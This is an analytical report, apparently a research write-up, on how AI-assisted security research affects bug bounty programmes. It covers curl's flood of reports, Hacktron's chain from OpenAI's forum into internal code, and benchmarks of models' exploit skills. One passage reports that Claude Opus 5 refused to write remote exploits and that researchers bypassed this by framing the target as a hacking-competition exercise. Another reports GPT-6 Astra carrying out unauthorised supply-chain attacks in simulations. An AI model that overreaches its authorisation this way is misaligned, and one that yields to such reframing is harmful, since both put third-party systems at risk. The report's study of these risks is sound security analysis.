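Some reports now come from companies that build systems to search for flaws automatically and give their work away, partly for publicity. AISLE (2026), a security company, announced in October that its system had found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in that month's release. The announcement is advertising, but it quotes Stenberg, who praised the company's "detailed and accurate findings" and the skilled people who checked them. He had asked AISLE for a full review in August, after months of good reports.

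AISLE also says it found these flaws after other AI systems had reported no more flaws. This fits Stenberg's report in May that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a single low-severity problem in its first scan of curl. A developer that scans its code with one strong model and finds nothing shouldn't conclude that the code is safe, since an attacker may use a different system or search for longer.

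Anthropic runs OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws. In September, an Anthropic employee used it to find a flaw in how curl handles uploads. After a transfer failed, curl kept using memory it had already released, and a malicious server could fill that memory with its own instructions. Stenberg graded the flaw high and shortened the release cycle by two weeks to get the fix out, though he thought a real attack would probably only crash the program. As of May, curl had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023.

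In November, OSS Scanner reported 45 more vulnerabilities to curl in an automated email. Stenberg (2026) described how the maintainers assessed them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 described real problems, but only five of these were vulnerabilities. The change suggested in the completely wrong report would have introduced the flaw that the report warned about. curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so a year earlier it might have confirmed more of the same 45 reports as vulnerabilities. AISLE's claim that 28 of its 29 findings in August were "valid" is hard to compare with either of the scanner's figures because it is unclear from the announcement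 whether ordinary bugs count.

The accurate reports still created a lot of work. When Stenberg wrote about them two weeks later, curl still had 11 of the bugs to fix. Many involved combinations of settings that users were unlikely to choose, and he wrote that curl might leave the scheme if the findings stayed so trivial. The serious flaw in September is a good reason to stay, but a count of reports wouldn't have distinguished it from the trivial ones.

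### How programmes have responded

Anthropic's requirement of a working proof of concept should stop most reports of invented flaws, which can't be demonstrated. But it has become less useful for separating important flaws from trivial ones. Stenberg writes that building a demonstration used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". OSS Scanner supplied demonstrations with its 45 reports, but 40 of the reports didn't describe a vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues hoped that programmes could use the completeness of the evidence to pick out the reports worth paying for, which now seems less likely to work. The requirement has also become easier for honest newcomers to meet, if they can afford a good model.

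Anthropic's other rule, closing false or theoretical AI-written reports as "Not Applicable", can hurt beginners more. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a programme closes a report this way. A beginner who wants to build a record under one name keeps the penalty, even for an honest misunderstanding, while someone who sends junk in bulk can open a new account. Programmes can avoid this by closing a first mistake as "Informative", which carries no penalty.

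In early 2026, Stenberg said he wanted HackerOne to offer stronger controls, including limits on how often people could report and a minimum account age. Such thresholds keep out throwaway accounts but also first-time researchers, and curl's records suggest that these researchers matter. By late 2024, 27 people had shared its 69 rewards. Harry Sintonen had earned 25, and the 22 people with only one or two each had together earned another 25. A rule that admitted only people with several accepted reports would have shut out many of these 22, unless they had first built their reputation on other programmes.

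Bans and public ridicule also worked poorly. Banned users could return under new names, and according to LWN, shaming reduced the bad reports but didn't end them. Stenberg believed that many of the senders sincerely thought they were helping. Public ridicule may also discourage beginners who have found a real vulnerability but can't be sure they are right.

He also rejected a refundable entry fee. Collecting small sums from many countries is awkward, and a fee would deter some people who have found real flaws. But it would charge senders of bulk reports for each attempt, and a company with a finance department might find it more practical than a volunteer project does. The fee would still be hardest on researchers in poor countries.

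Automated checks have worked better for proposed changes to curl's code than for reports. A change has to pass about 200 automated jobs before a person needs to look at it. These jobs can detect that a change breaks something, but a person still has to judge whether strange behaviour endangers users. Even with the checks, AI-assisted changes became so common by October that the maintainers limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, as Stenberg explained in his weekly letter of 24 October 2026. That limit seems fair to newcomers, since a careful beginner rarely has more than two open.

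OpenAI has chosen to pay more for good reports instead of restricting who may send them, although its loyalty bonus puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Clubic notes that OpenAI doesn't present its November bonuses as an answer to AI-written reports.

curl's most drastic measure was to stop accepting reports altogether. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that its HackerOne form would close from 1 July to 3 August. The maintainers returned to work they had neglected and felt much better for it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he reported that no emergency had come up, and that no worried company had bought a support contract to get help during the break. He admitted that he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything. When the form reopened, the first report arrived within 30 minutes.

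A researcher who found a flaw in July had to wait to submit it, with a growing risk that someone else would report it first, while an attacker could use it immediately. A month without reports would be hard to justify for a developer that holds millions of private conversations. Such a developer can hire more people to read reports, which curl couldn't afford to do.

In October, after a week with about ten new reports a day, curl began handling low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg expected outsiders to help check the reports and fixes, and accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Beginners can now see how the maintainers judge other people's reports, which should help them write better ones. An AI developer would gain much less from this approach, because outsiders can't read its server code to correct it.

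### What the counts leave out

A programme's totals include only the flaws that people report to it, not those they sell or keep for an attack. Stenberg thought in April that attackers using the same tools could find as many problems as the researchers were reporting, before maintainers had time to fix them. The reports show that people with AI tools can find such flaws, but not how many attackers have done so.

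Duplicates could help to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of researchers finds 40 flaws in a product, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second group found 12 of the first group's 40, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find every flaw, then its 30 finds are about 30% of the total, so the product has about 100 flaws:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

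Together, the two groups have found 58 different flaws, which leaves 42 unfound. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The method fails if both groups search in the same way. If they use the same model and 24 flaws appear on both lists, the estimate falls to 50, of which they have found 46. The product then seems to have few flaws left, even though it may still have all the ones that the model is bad at finding. This is a realistic danger, because Stenberg has noticed very detailed duplicates among curl's AI-assisted reports. Developers could still make a rough estimate by comparing reports from researchers who use different tools, but outsiders can't, because neither OpenAI's totals nor the figures from Anthropic's page include the number of duplicates.

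A rise in reports can mean that the software has become worse, that more people are searching, or that the programme now pays for things it used to reject. At curl, the age of a flaw helps to show which explanation applies. In 2026 AISLE found an authentication flaw that had been in the code for 25 years, so its discovery reflects better searching. Curl's advisories state which versions each flaw affects, so anyone can check the age of the others. The public rarely learns when a flaw first appeared on a server belonging to OpenAI or Anthropic. The increase in OpenAI's rewards from nine a month to 17 might therefore mean that its products became less secure, or that researchers found more of the flaws that were already there.

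## Case reports: researchers who broke into AI developers' systems

In a bug bounty programme's totals, a minor flaw and a serious break-in each count as one reward. In 2026 OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward to three researchers who had used a competitor's model to reach OpenAI's internal code. The researchers work for Hacktron, a company that sells security testing, and their account is detailed enough to follow the attack from one system to the next.

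### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

Another company, Discourse, makes the software for OpenAI's public help forum and hosts it. Users can log in with their OpenAI accounts. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini had spent a few months studying AI developers and suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use this login to get into other OpenAI services. To test this, they first had to break into the forum.

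On 23 July the researchers examined how Discourse handles uploaded pictures. Discourse passed some formats to libheif, an open-source library that decodes them. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the Discourse software and asked it to look for security problems in libheif. Claude found that this copy lacked fixes libheif's maintainers had already made. An attacker could therefore take control of the server by uploading a specially made picture.

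A fix for the flaw already existed, so it was not a zero-day. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked Hacktron's account against published advisories and found that the flaw had had a CVE number and a public fix since 19 May. The fix had not reached the forum because Discourse built its software on Debian, a free operating system that was still distributing an older version of the library. According to Hacktron, this was because the maintainers had changed the code a year earlier without marking the change as a security fix or obtaining a CVE number. The two accounts could both be right if someone assigned the number long after the change.

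On 24 July Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit, but it worked only with a standard protection switched off that makes it hard to predict where a program keeps things in memory. Several more sessions failed to get past that protection. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the same evening. Within three hours it had produced a working exploit for a researcher's own computer, and by six the next morning it had one for a local copy of the forum software. The researchers then left it to work alone against a Discourse-hosted forum they had set up themselves. When they checked at ten, it had broken in. They ran the resulting program against OpenAI's forum and gained control of that too.

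The forum server held login tokens, strings of characters that prove a user has already logged in. The forum needed them only to identify its users, but the tokens OpenAI had issued to it also worked for ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI had thus put a weakly protected forum and its main products within the same trust boundary, the line that separates parts of a system with different privileges. According to Hacktron, an intruder in any other service that used the OpenAI login could have gained the same access. The victims didn't have to click on anything, although CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that only some of the forum's users were exposed.

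The researchers confirmed that they could take over accounts, then reported the flaw through Bugcrowd. A few hours later they entered the account of an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex to the company's repositories on GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code. They told Codex to propose a change to a documentation file in OpenAI's main internal repository, then stopped. The proposal carried Hacktron's name, and OpenAI didn't accept it, according to Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI’s systems*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The researchers reached the repository less than 72 hours after they first looked at the image software.

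They did not reach model weights. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository contains important software and algorithmic material but is not believed to contain the weights. A thief couldn't have used it to run OpenAI's models, but might have learned a lot about how to build similar ones.

It is unclear how much an attacker could have taken. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, a web page about the wider project, lists a "dump of OpenAI private repositories" as one thing the flaw could have allowed. The researchers demonstrated less than that. They proposed one change and say they avoided looking at any internal code. An agent that can propose changes to a repository can usually read it, so an attacker could probably have copied at least some files. But nobody tested whether the employee had access to every part of the repository, or whether copying it in bulk would have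 set off an alarm. Bounty programs ask researchers to stop early for good reasons, and only OpenAI's own logs and access records could answer those questions.

### How much the models contributed

Pedhapati told CBS News that he would have needed two to three months to do this alone without AI. How much time AI saved him depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
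|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 60 to 90 days | 3 days | 20 to 30 times |
| Person-days, if all three researchers worked throughout | 60 to 90 | 9 | 7 to 10 times |
| Hours of human work, reading Hacktron's "few hours" as ten | 350 to 520 | 10 | 35 to 52 times |

All three rows rely on one person's estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand. They also leave out the months the team had already spent learning about AI developers' systems, which would have helped with or without a model. AI very likely saved some time, but we can't tell from this case whether it cut the time by a factor of seven or fifty.

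The comparison between the two Claude models has a similar weakness. Opus 4.8 failed in several sessions and Opus 5 succeeded in its first, which suggests a real difference. But if Opus 4.8 had a one-in-five chance of success in each session, it would still fail four times in a row 41% of the time. By the evening of 24 July the researchers also had a partly working exploit and two days' experience with the target, and Opus 5 may have benefited from both.

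According to Mint, the researchers used a special version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic provides to qualified security workers. Ordinary refusals therefore probably didn't limit it, which makes the difference between the models look larger. Opus 5 refused to write exploits for remote systems, but the researchers got around this by making their test forum look like an exercise from a hacking competition. The program it wrote then worked on OpenAI's forum. Anthropic could reply that the model was attacking a server its users were entitled to attack, though a model has no reliable way to check who owns a server. Anthropic declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit.

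The cost of less than $3,000 often mentioned in press coverage covers model use over the whole two-month HEIF Heist project, in which Hacktron also attacked Slack, Meta and other companies. Hacktron gives no separate figure for OpenAI, and the total excludes wages. If three researchers worked full time for two months, they put in about 1,050 hours. At $100 an hour, the lowest rate Pesoli and colleagues assumed for expert checking, their time would cost $105,000, or 35 times the cost of the models.

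The human part also required unusual skill. The same team had previously broken into products from Apple, Google and Facebook, so the case is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with Claude. Hacktron writes that the work wasn't completely autonomous and that "skilled human guidance remained important". This is more believable because it is an awkward admission for Hacktron, which advertises its product as a platform that tests security "without human intervention".

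In RAND's categories, the team had roughly an OC2 attacker's money and time, but more people and probably more skill. The case is a reason to think some of RAND's 2024 ratings are out of date, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence agencies. CBS News suggests that an enemy state could do the same, possibly faster, but a state with hundreds of specialists could probably have done so before these models existed.

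The later attacks may matter more to other companies than the first one. The researchers usually took one or two days to adapt the exploit to a new company, often without knowing which version of the library the company used. A defender who relies on attackers having to start afresh with each target would therefore have less time than before. The researchers sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them, but they say Shopify is the only company they know to have noticed them. Others may have noticed without saying so.

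### Other ways across a trust boundary

In December 2025 the security company BeyondTrust reported a flaw in Codex that let an attacker steal the tokens Codex used to access a user's GitHub account. Programmers usually work in a separate, named copy of a project, called a branch. TechRadar's *Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex* explains that Codex didn't properly check the branch's name when it prepared its workspace, so a malicious name could run as a command. Because programmers share branches, one such name could affect several people on the same project.

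The ordinary software around the model acted on the planted text, so engineers could fix the flaw like any other software bug, even though the attack resembles prompt injection. OpenAI added checks on the names. It also reduced the tokens' lifetime and permissions, much as it later narrowed the permissions of the forum tokens. Restricting the tokens may matter more than checking the names, because it also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws.

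Parameter's attack on ChatGPT's shared links crossed a boundary inside a web page, between a shared document and the viewer's account. According to menow.fr's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées*, a document that someone sends you should not gain the powers of your account when you look at it. Parameter's document could list the victim's conversations, read them, and use ChatGPT's internal interfaces to act on the victim's behalf. Keeping their own chats unshared would not have protected victims, and neither would checking the address, because the link was a genuine ChatGPT link.

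Two further flaws exposed tokens at OpenAI. In 2025, Hacktron found that an attacker could use a weakness in one of OpenAI's websites to take over tabs in its Atlas browser and steal login tokens. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher named Krut got ChatGPT to query an internal service in Microsoft's Azure cloud. This service issues a token that could have given him access to the cloud infrastructure OpenAI uses.

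In February 2026, Hacktron announced a critical flaw in Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, and received $10,000 for finding it. An attacker could take over a programmer's computer if the programmer opened a malicious website. The flaw affected the editor's users, and an attacker could have used it to reach Google's own systems only if someone with access to those systems used the editor.

| Case | What the attacker controls | Boundary that failed | What came within reach |
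|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron, OpenAI forum | An uploaded picture | Forum tokens also worked for ChatGPT and Codex | Employees' accounts and an internal repository |
| BeyondTrust, Codex | The name of a branch | Codex ran the name as a command beside a GitHub token | Users' code |
| Parameter, ChatGPT | A shared chat | A preview could run code in the main page | Private chats and actions in the account |
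| Krut, ChatGPT | A web address | ChatGPT could query an internal cloud service | Cloud infrastructure used by OpenAI |
| Hacktron, Antigravity | A website | The site could run code outside the browser | A programmer's computer |

These attacks went through software that connects the model to accounts, files and other services, and none required defeating a model's safeguards on the developer's side. A developer adds more of this connecting software each time it gives an agent something new to do.

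### Successful attacks told by security firms

These cases can't show how often attacks succeed, with or without AI, because people publish them when the attack worked. In June 2026, Hacktron's research page listed 21 posts, most of which announced a flaw the company had found or exploited. If a team tries 20 developers and gets into only one, its report of that success will look much the same as if it had got into all 20.

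The case reports also can't show whether AI developers are less secure than other companies. Pedhapati, who has seen more of AI developers' weaknesses than most people, thinks many developers aren't building their systems on the assumption that anyone can hack them. He told CBS News that OpenAI and Anthropic were "speed running". But his team used the same image library against OpenAI, Slack, Meta and GitHub's product for large companies, and in February it announced a critical flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling access.

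Ordinary security may not be good enough for a company with OpenAI's secrets. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CBS News that the technology is clearly relevant to national security, and that developers alone currently decide how much risk is acceptable. If Hacktron's account is accurate, a single intrusion that reached internal code in three days is enough to support the argument for stronger security, without a comparison with Slack.

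Outsiders can check much of the account. OpenAI confirmed that it fixed the flaw and paid for it, Discourse published an advisory, and Debian issued its update on 8 August. But outsiders can't check the part about AI: how many sessions Opus 4.8 failed in, how often a person stepped in, and what the models would have missed without help. Anthropic presumably has records of those sessions and could confirm the main points without publishing the exploit.

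The firms also have a commercial interest in what they report. BeyondTrust, which sells access control, concluded from its Codex finding that companies must learn to govern the identities of AI agents. Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, concluded that AI is removing the protection that complex software used to have. The flaws were real, and a commercial interest doesn't make either conclusion wrong, but such firms are likely to choose dramatic examples and describe the worst that could have happened. To its credit, menow.fr told readers that Parameter's report did not establish a campaign of theft.

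### How quickly the developers made repairs

| Flaw | Date of report | Time to first repair | Time to last listed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum tokens | 25 July 2026 | About 14 hours | The same |
| Discourse's image handling | 25 July 2026 | Two days | The same |
| ChatGPT's shared links | 18 October 2026 | No more than eight days | The same |
| Codex's branch names | 16 December 2025 | Seven days | 45 days |

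The Discourse figure is based on the account from Hacktron, which says a fix was ready on the Monday after its Saturday report. Mint says the fix came that same Saturday.

All of these times are shorter than the 52-day median that Sridhar and Ng found for ordinary programmes. But these flaws were more serious than most, and the professionals who reported them knew how to get attention. Besides using Bugcrowd, the Hacktron researchers messaged friends at OpenAI. BeyondTrust apparently had to wait longer. The timeline in its *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* shows a first reply after six days and a hotfix the next day. OpenAI made two more rounds of changes in January, the last on the 30th. It graded the flaw critical on 5 February, after all the listed repairs were in place, and gave permission to publish the same day.

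A repair time measured from the report also leaves out the time between the intrusion and its discovery, which matters most in a real attack. Hacktron entered the forum between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, and OpenAI confirmed its repair at 22:49, about 17 hours later. Nothing in Hacktron's account suggests that OpenAI noticed the intrusion before the researchers reported it. A criminal would not have reported it and could have kept access until someone found out.

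The slowest repair in the Hacktron case was Debian's update, which came 81 days after the public fix, going by Cornelißen's date for that fix. OpenAI has little influence over Debian's schedule, but it decides what a forum token can do. By narrowing the tokens, it protected ChatGPT accounts from the next flaw in the forum as well as from this one.

### Whether the awards were too low

Simon Willison remarked that $5,000 might be low for Parameter's find, and the same criticism could apply even more to Hacktron's $6,500. OpenAI was then advertising up to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings, and few findings seem more exceptional than a way into the company's own code.

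OpenAI answered in a comment in Hacktron's timeline that it had explicitly excluded the forum from its bounty, and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". Reports by NDTV Profit and others that the break-in was part of the bounty programme are therefore only partly right, since the login flaw qualified but the attack on the forum did not. Mint also mentions a safe-harbour arrangement, but OpenAI's promise covers testing that complies with its policy, so the researchers may not have been protected when they broke into the forum.

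The exclusion is defensible. OpenAI can't give strangers permission to attack another company's servers, and paying generously for successful attacks would undermine the exclusion. Discourse has its own bounty programme, and Hacktron reported the image flaw there. On this view, OpenAI was paying for a badly configured login. The amount matches the $6,500 that OpenAI said it used to pay for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, so it may have paid the going rate for an account takeover and added nothing for the repository.

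The flaw was serious because of what it gave access to, and Hacktron could prove that only by going through the excluded forum. If the researchers had obeyed the exclusion, they could have reported only a suspicion that OpenAI's forum tokens were too powerful. A busy triage team might well have closed such a report for lack of proof, even though OpenAI's engineers could have tested the suspicion themselves by checking the tokens' permissions. A programme could accept well-argued reports about connections between excluded systems and its own, and have its staff do the testing that outsiders aren't allowed to do.

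Basing rewards on a flaw's full consequences also has a drawback. After sending their first report, the researchers entered the employee's account to show how serious the flaw was. If OpenAI paid much more for that step, other researchers would have a reason to go further into real people's accounts. OpenAI could avoid this by using its own records to work out the worst likely outcome and setting the reward to match, however far the researcher had gone.

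Parameter's award is harder to explain by scope, because ChatGPT is a core product and OpenAI had raised the report to its highest grade. Parameter called the result account takeover, but its $5,000 award was less than OpenAI's own example reward for a one-click takeover. OpenAI may have disagreed with that description. Parameter may have received more after OpenAI revised its rewards on 2 November, but Infobae's article of the same day mentions only the original award, and no larger payment is publicly known. Hacktron was paid by mid-September, too early to benefit from the revision.

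The $6,500 was excellent pay for a few hours of human time but a small contribution to two months' work by three people, although other companies may also have paid the researchers for flaws in their systems. According to CBS News, the researchers also hoped to get access to OpenAI's more capable cyber models, which have fewer restrictions. The Wall Street Journal's coverage also had some value for their firm, which sells security testing.

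An independent researcher with no product to advertise gains less from publicity. In Bugcrowd's *URGENT*, Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, says that ChatGPT showed him detailed information that came from neither his account nor his uploads. He says his report received the top grade and a $2,000 reward. His explanation, that data had leaked between users, is only a hypothesis, and requilence's similar report turned out to describe an invented answer. But if the grade and reward are as he says, an independent researcher could earn $2,000 for a report graded critical.

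Low rewards may therefore affect who reports flaws as well as how many people do. Firms will keep looking for spectacular flaws for the publicity, but people who depend on the money have more reason to work elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that extra money at Google worked best for the company's most sensitive systems. If the same is true of AI developers, it would seem sensible for them to pay more for reports of routes into their internal code.

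## Controlled tests of how much models help an attacker

Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI doesn't show how much the Claude models contributed, because three experienced people chose the target and decided what to try next. In a controlled test, researchers give several models the same task and check every result the same way. In the main tests of 2025 and 2026, the models worked alone.

### The stages of an attack

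An attack on a company's systems can involve finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it, and moving through the network to something worth taking.

Finding a flaw largely means reading code, and an attacker can have many copies of a model read different files at once. Writing an exploit is harder to divide up. A flaw may at first let the attacker overwrite only a few bytes of memory. The attacker then has to work out what lies next to them, use that limited control to gain more, and get past the system's protections. Moving through a network may not require a new flaw, since a stolen password or a careless setting is often enough, but the attacker has to keep track of dozens of steps over many hours.

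A model can get better at one stage of an attack without getting better at the others. It might be good at spotting suspicious code but unable to exploit it, or good at writing exploits but fail partway through a network intrusion. Attackers can also skip stages. Hacktron's researchers used a flaw that already had a public fix, so they needed an exploit but didn't have to discover the flaw themselves.

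### Finding and fixing flaws for money

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI agents could have earned from real bounties. The researchers rebuilt 25 open-source systems as they were before the maintainers fixed 40 known flaws, which had earned rewards of $10 to $30,485. They set three tasks for each flaw. In Detect, the agent had to find a flaw and write an exploit for it without hints. In Exploit, it received the original bounty report and had to exploit the flaw described there. In Patch, it received details of the flaw and had to fix it without breaking the program. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

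The Detect task is hard to grade because an agent may find a different flaw from the one the tester had in mind. Zhang and colleagues ran each exploit against the original system and against versions with one flaw fixed. If an exploit worked on the original but failed on a fixed version, the agent had found the flaw fixed in that version. For example, the platform Lunary let users delete projects belonging to other organisations. One agent's exploit deleted such a project, but failed on the version that checked who owned the project.

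| Agent and model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with o3-high | 12.5% ($3,720) | 47.5% | 90% ($14,152) |
| OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini | 5% ($2,400) | 32.5% | 90% ($14,422) |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% ($1,350) | 57.5% | 87.5% ($13,862) |
| Researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% ($1,025) | 67.5% | 60% ($11,285) |
| Researchers' own agent with o3-high | 0% ($0) | 37.5% | 35% ($3,216) |

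The agents did far better when told what the flaw was. Even naming only the general type of weakness raised the value of the flaws that all eight tested agents detected from $9,700 to $18,705. The high Patch scores suggest that these agents were better at defence than at attack, but the Patch task didn't require them to find the flaw first, as a defender must.

The software around the model also mattered. o3-high fixed 90% of the flaws when it ran in Codex, but 35% when it ran in the researchers' own agent. Any test therefore measures a model in a particular set-up, and an attacker may have a better one.

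Codex with o3-high detected flaws worth $3,720 in bounties. Its model use cost an estimated $123, apparently for the whole set of Detect tasks. A real programme would have closed the agent's reports as duplicates without paying, because the owners had already paid someone for every one of these flaws. No agent earned the largest reward, which was worth more than any agent's total.

These were the models of spring 2025. Their low Detect scores don't describe the models that curl's reporters were using a year later.

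### Turning a flaw into an exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the second stage on a much larger scale. It used 898 real vulnerabilities, of which 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each one, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent had two hours to run code it had no permission to run, and had to prove it had done so by retrieving a secret string it couldn't reach any other way.

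In the main test, the researchers switched off standard protections, such as unpredictable memory addresses. They then turned the protections on and repeated the tasks that each agent had solved.

| Model | Exploits, protections off | Exploits, protections on | Secrets retrieved through any flaw, protections off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
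| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws, but many of the rest may be impossible to exploit. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark's creators privately estimated that 60–70% of the flaws allow this kind of attack. If the true share is in the middle of that range, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the flaws that could be exploited this way.

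The last column, where the two models were almost level, is more relevant to an attacker than the first. A model scored a success only if it used the flaw it had been given, but an intruder can use any flaw that works. GPT-5.5 got in through a different flaw 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another.

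Their ranking is uncertain for other reasons too. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Its results also came from a collaboration with Anthropic in which only a Claude model judged whether the agent had used the intended flaw. When the researchers checked this judge against human experts on 58 cases, it made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit of the wrong flaw.

The protections stopped most of the exploits, including 71% of Mythos Preview's and 82% of GPT-5.5's. This is good evidence for keeping them on everywhere, but 45 working exploits are still a lot for a machine working alone for at most two hours on each. More time would have produced more exploits. In a separate run with a six-hour limit and the protections off, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still completing new tasks well after the second hour.

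GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for all 898. It succeeded on 120, so each exploit cost $259, including the cost of the failures. If a full run with the protections on cost the same, its 21 successes would cost about $1,480 each. Both figures are much less than the $30,000 that OpenAI now offers for a critical flaw in a core product. However, the benchmark gave the models the flaw and the source code, which an outsider attacking ChatGPT would not have.

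### Whether newer models find more flaws

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. But most of these benchmarks measure how well models write exploits. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

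One analysis of published vulnerabilities found that 21 large organisations recorded 262% more high and critical ones in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline, just after Anthropic gave some companies access to Mythos Preview. The increase doesn't establish how good the model is at finding flaws, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

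Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl after other AI tools had searched the code, which suggests the same thing. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improves on them more by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This would still help an attacker, who would waste less time on false or minor flaws. It would also save a bounty programme time if researchers used the better model to check their reports before sending them.

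### Moving through a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the third stage on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker begins with a foothold and must complete 32 steps to control all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

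In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in that range's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery.

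In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good at it and had nine successes between them, the newer one would lead by three or more about 18% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

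The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, while AISI's May post reports 3 of 10. Either result is close to that of the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, which helps explain why some people thought the two models were equal. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners the stronger version of Mythos Preview.

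AISI also uses a larger set of shorter tasks to estimate the speed of progress. It measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

The newest estimates are weak because only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI can therefore no longer tell how long a task would have to be for the model to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure and charge for model use). Without that limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate an estimate.

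### Results on later models

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against current, commercially available software and hardware. Irregular gave the models a goal but did not plant any flaws or tell the models how to attack. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy tasks and 30% on the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy tasks than on the medium ones, the labels may be only a rough guide to how difficult the tasks are for models.

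This design is closer to a real attack than ExploitGym's, because the model has to find the flaw itself, in a product that is still maintained. Irregular also tests complete operations, in which the attacker has to plan and recover from setbacks. The improvement over Mythos Preview was smaller in that test. Epoch AI lists success rates of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.

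In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches a victim through software that the victim gets from someone else. The finding is about what the model does unasked, not how skilled it is, but it should worry bounty hunters. A researcher whose agent acts outside a bounty programme's scope may lose the protection of safe harbour, even if he never told it to do so.

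### What one Chrome exploit cost

In April 2026 a researcher at Hacktron tested whether Claude Opus could write a complete exploit for Chrome. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) reports that over a week the models used 2.3 billion tokens, costing $2,283, and he spent about 20 hours getting them out of dead ends. The resulting exploit could start a program on the victim's computer.

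The target was easier than an up-to-date browser. He chose Chrome 138, which was nine major versions out of date, because the chat program Discord still included it. Both flaws he used were already public, and he ran the browser with its outer sandbox off, as in Discord's main window. An attacker would have needed a separate flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

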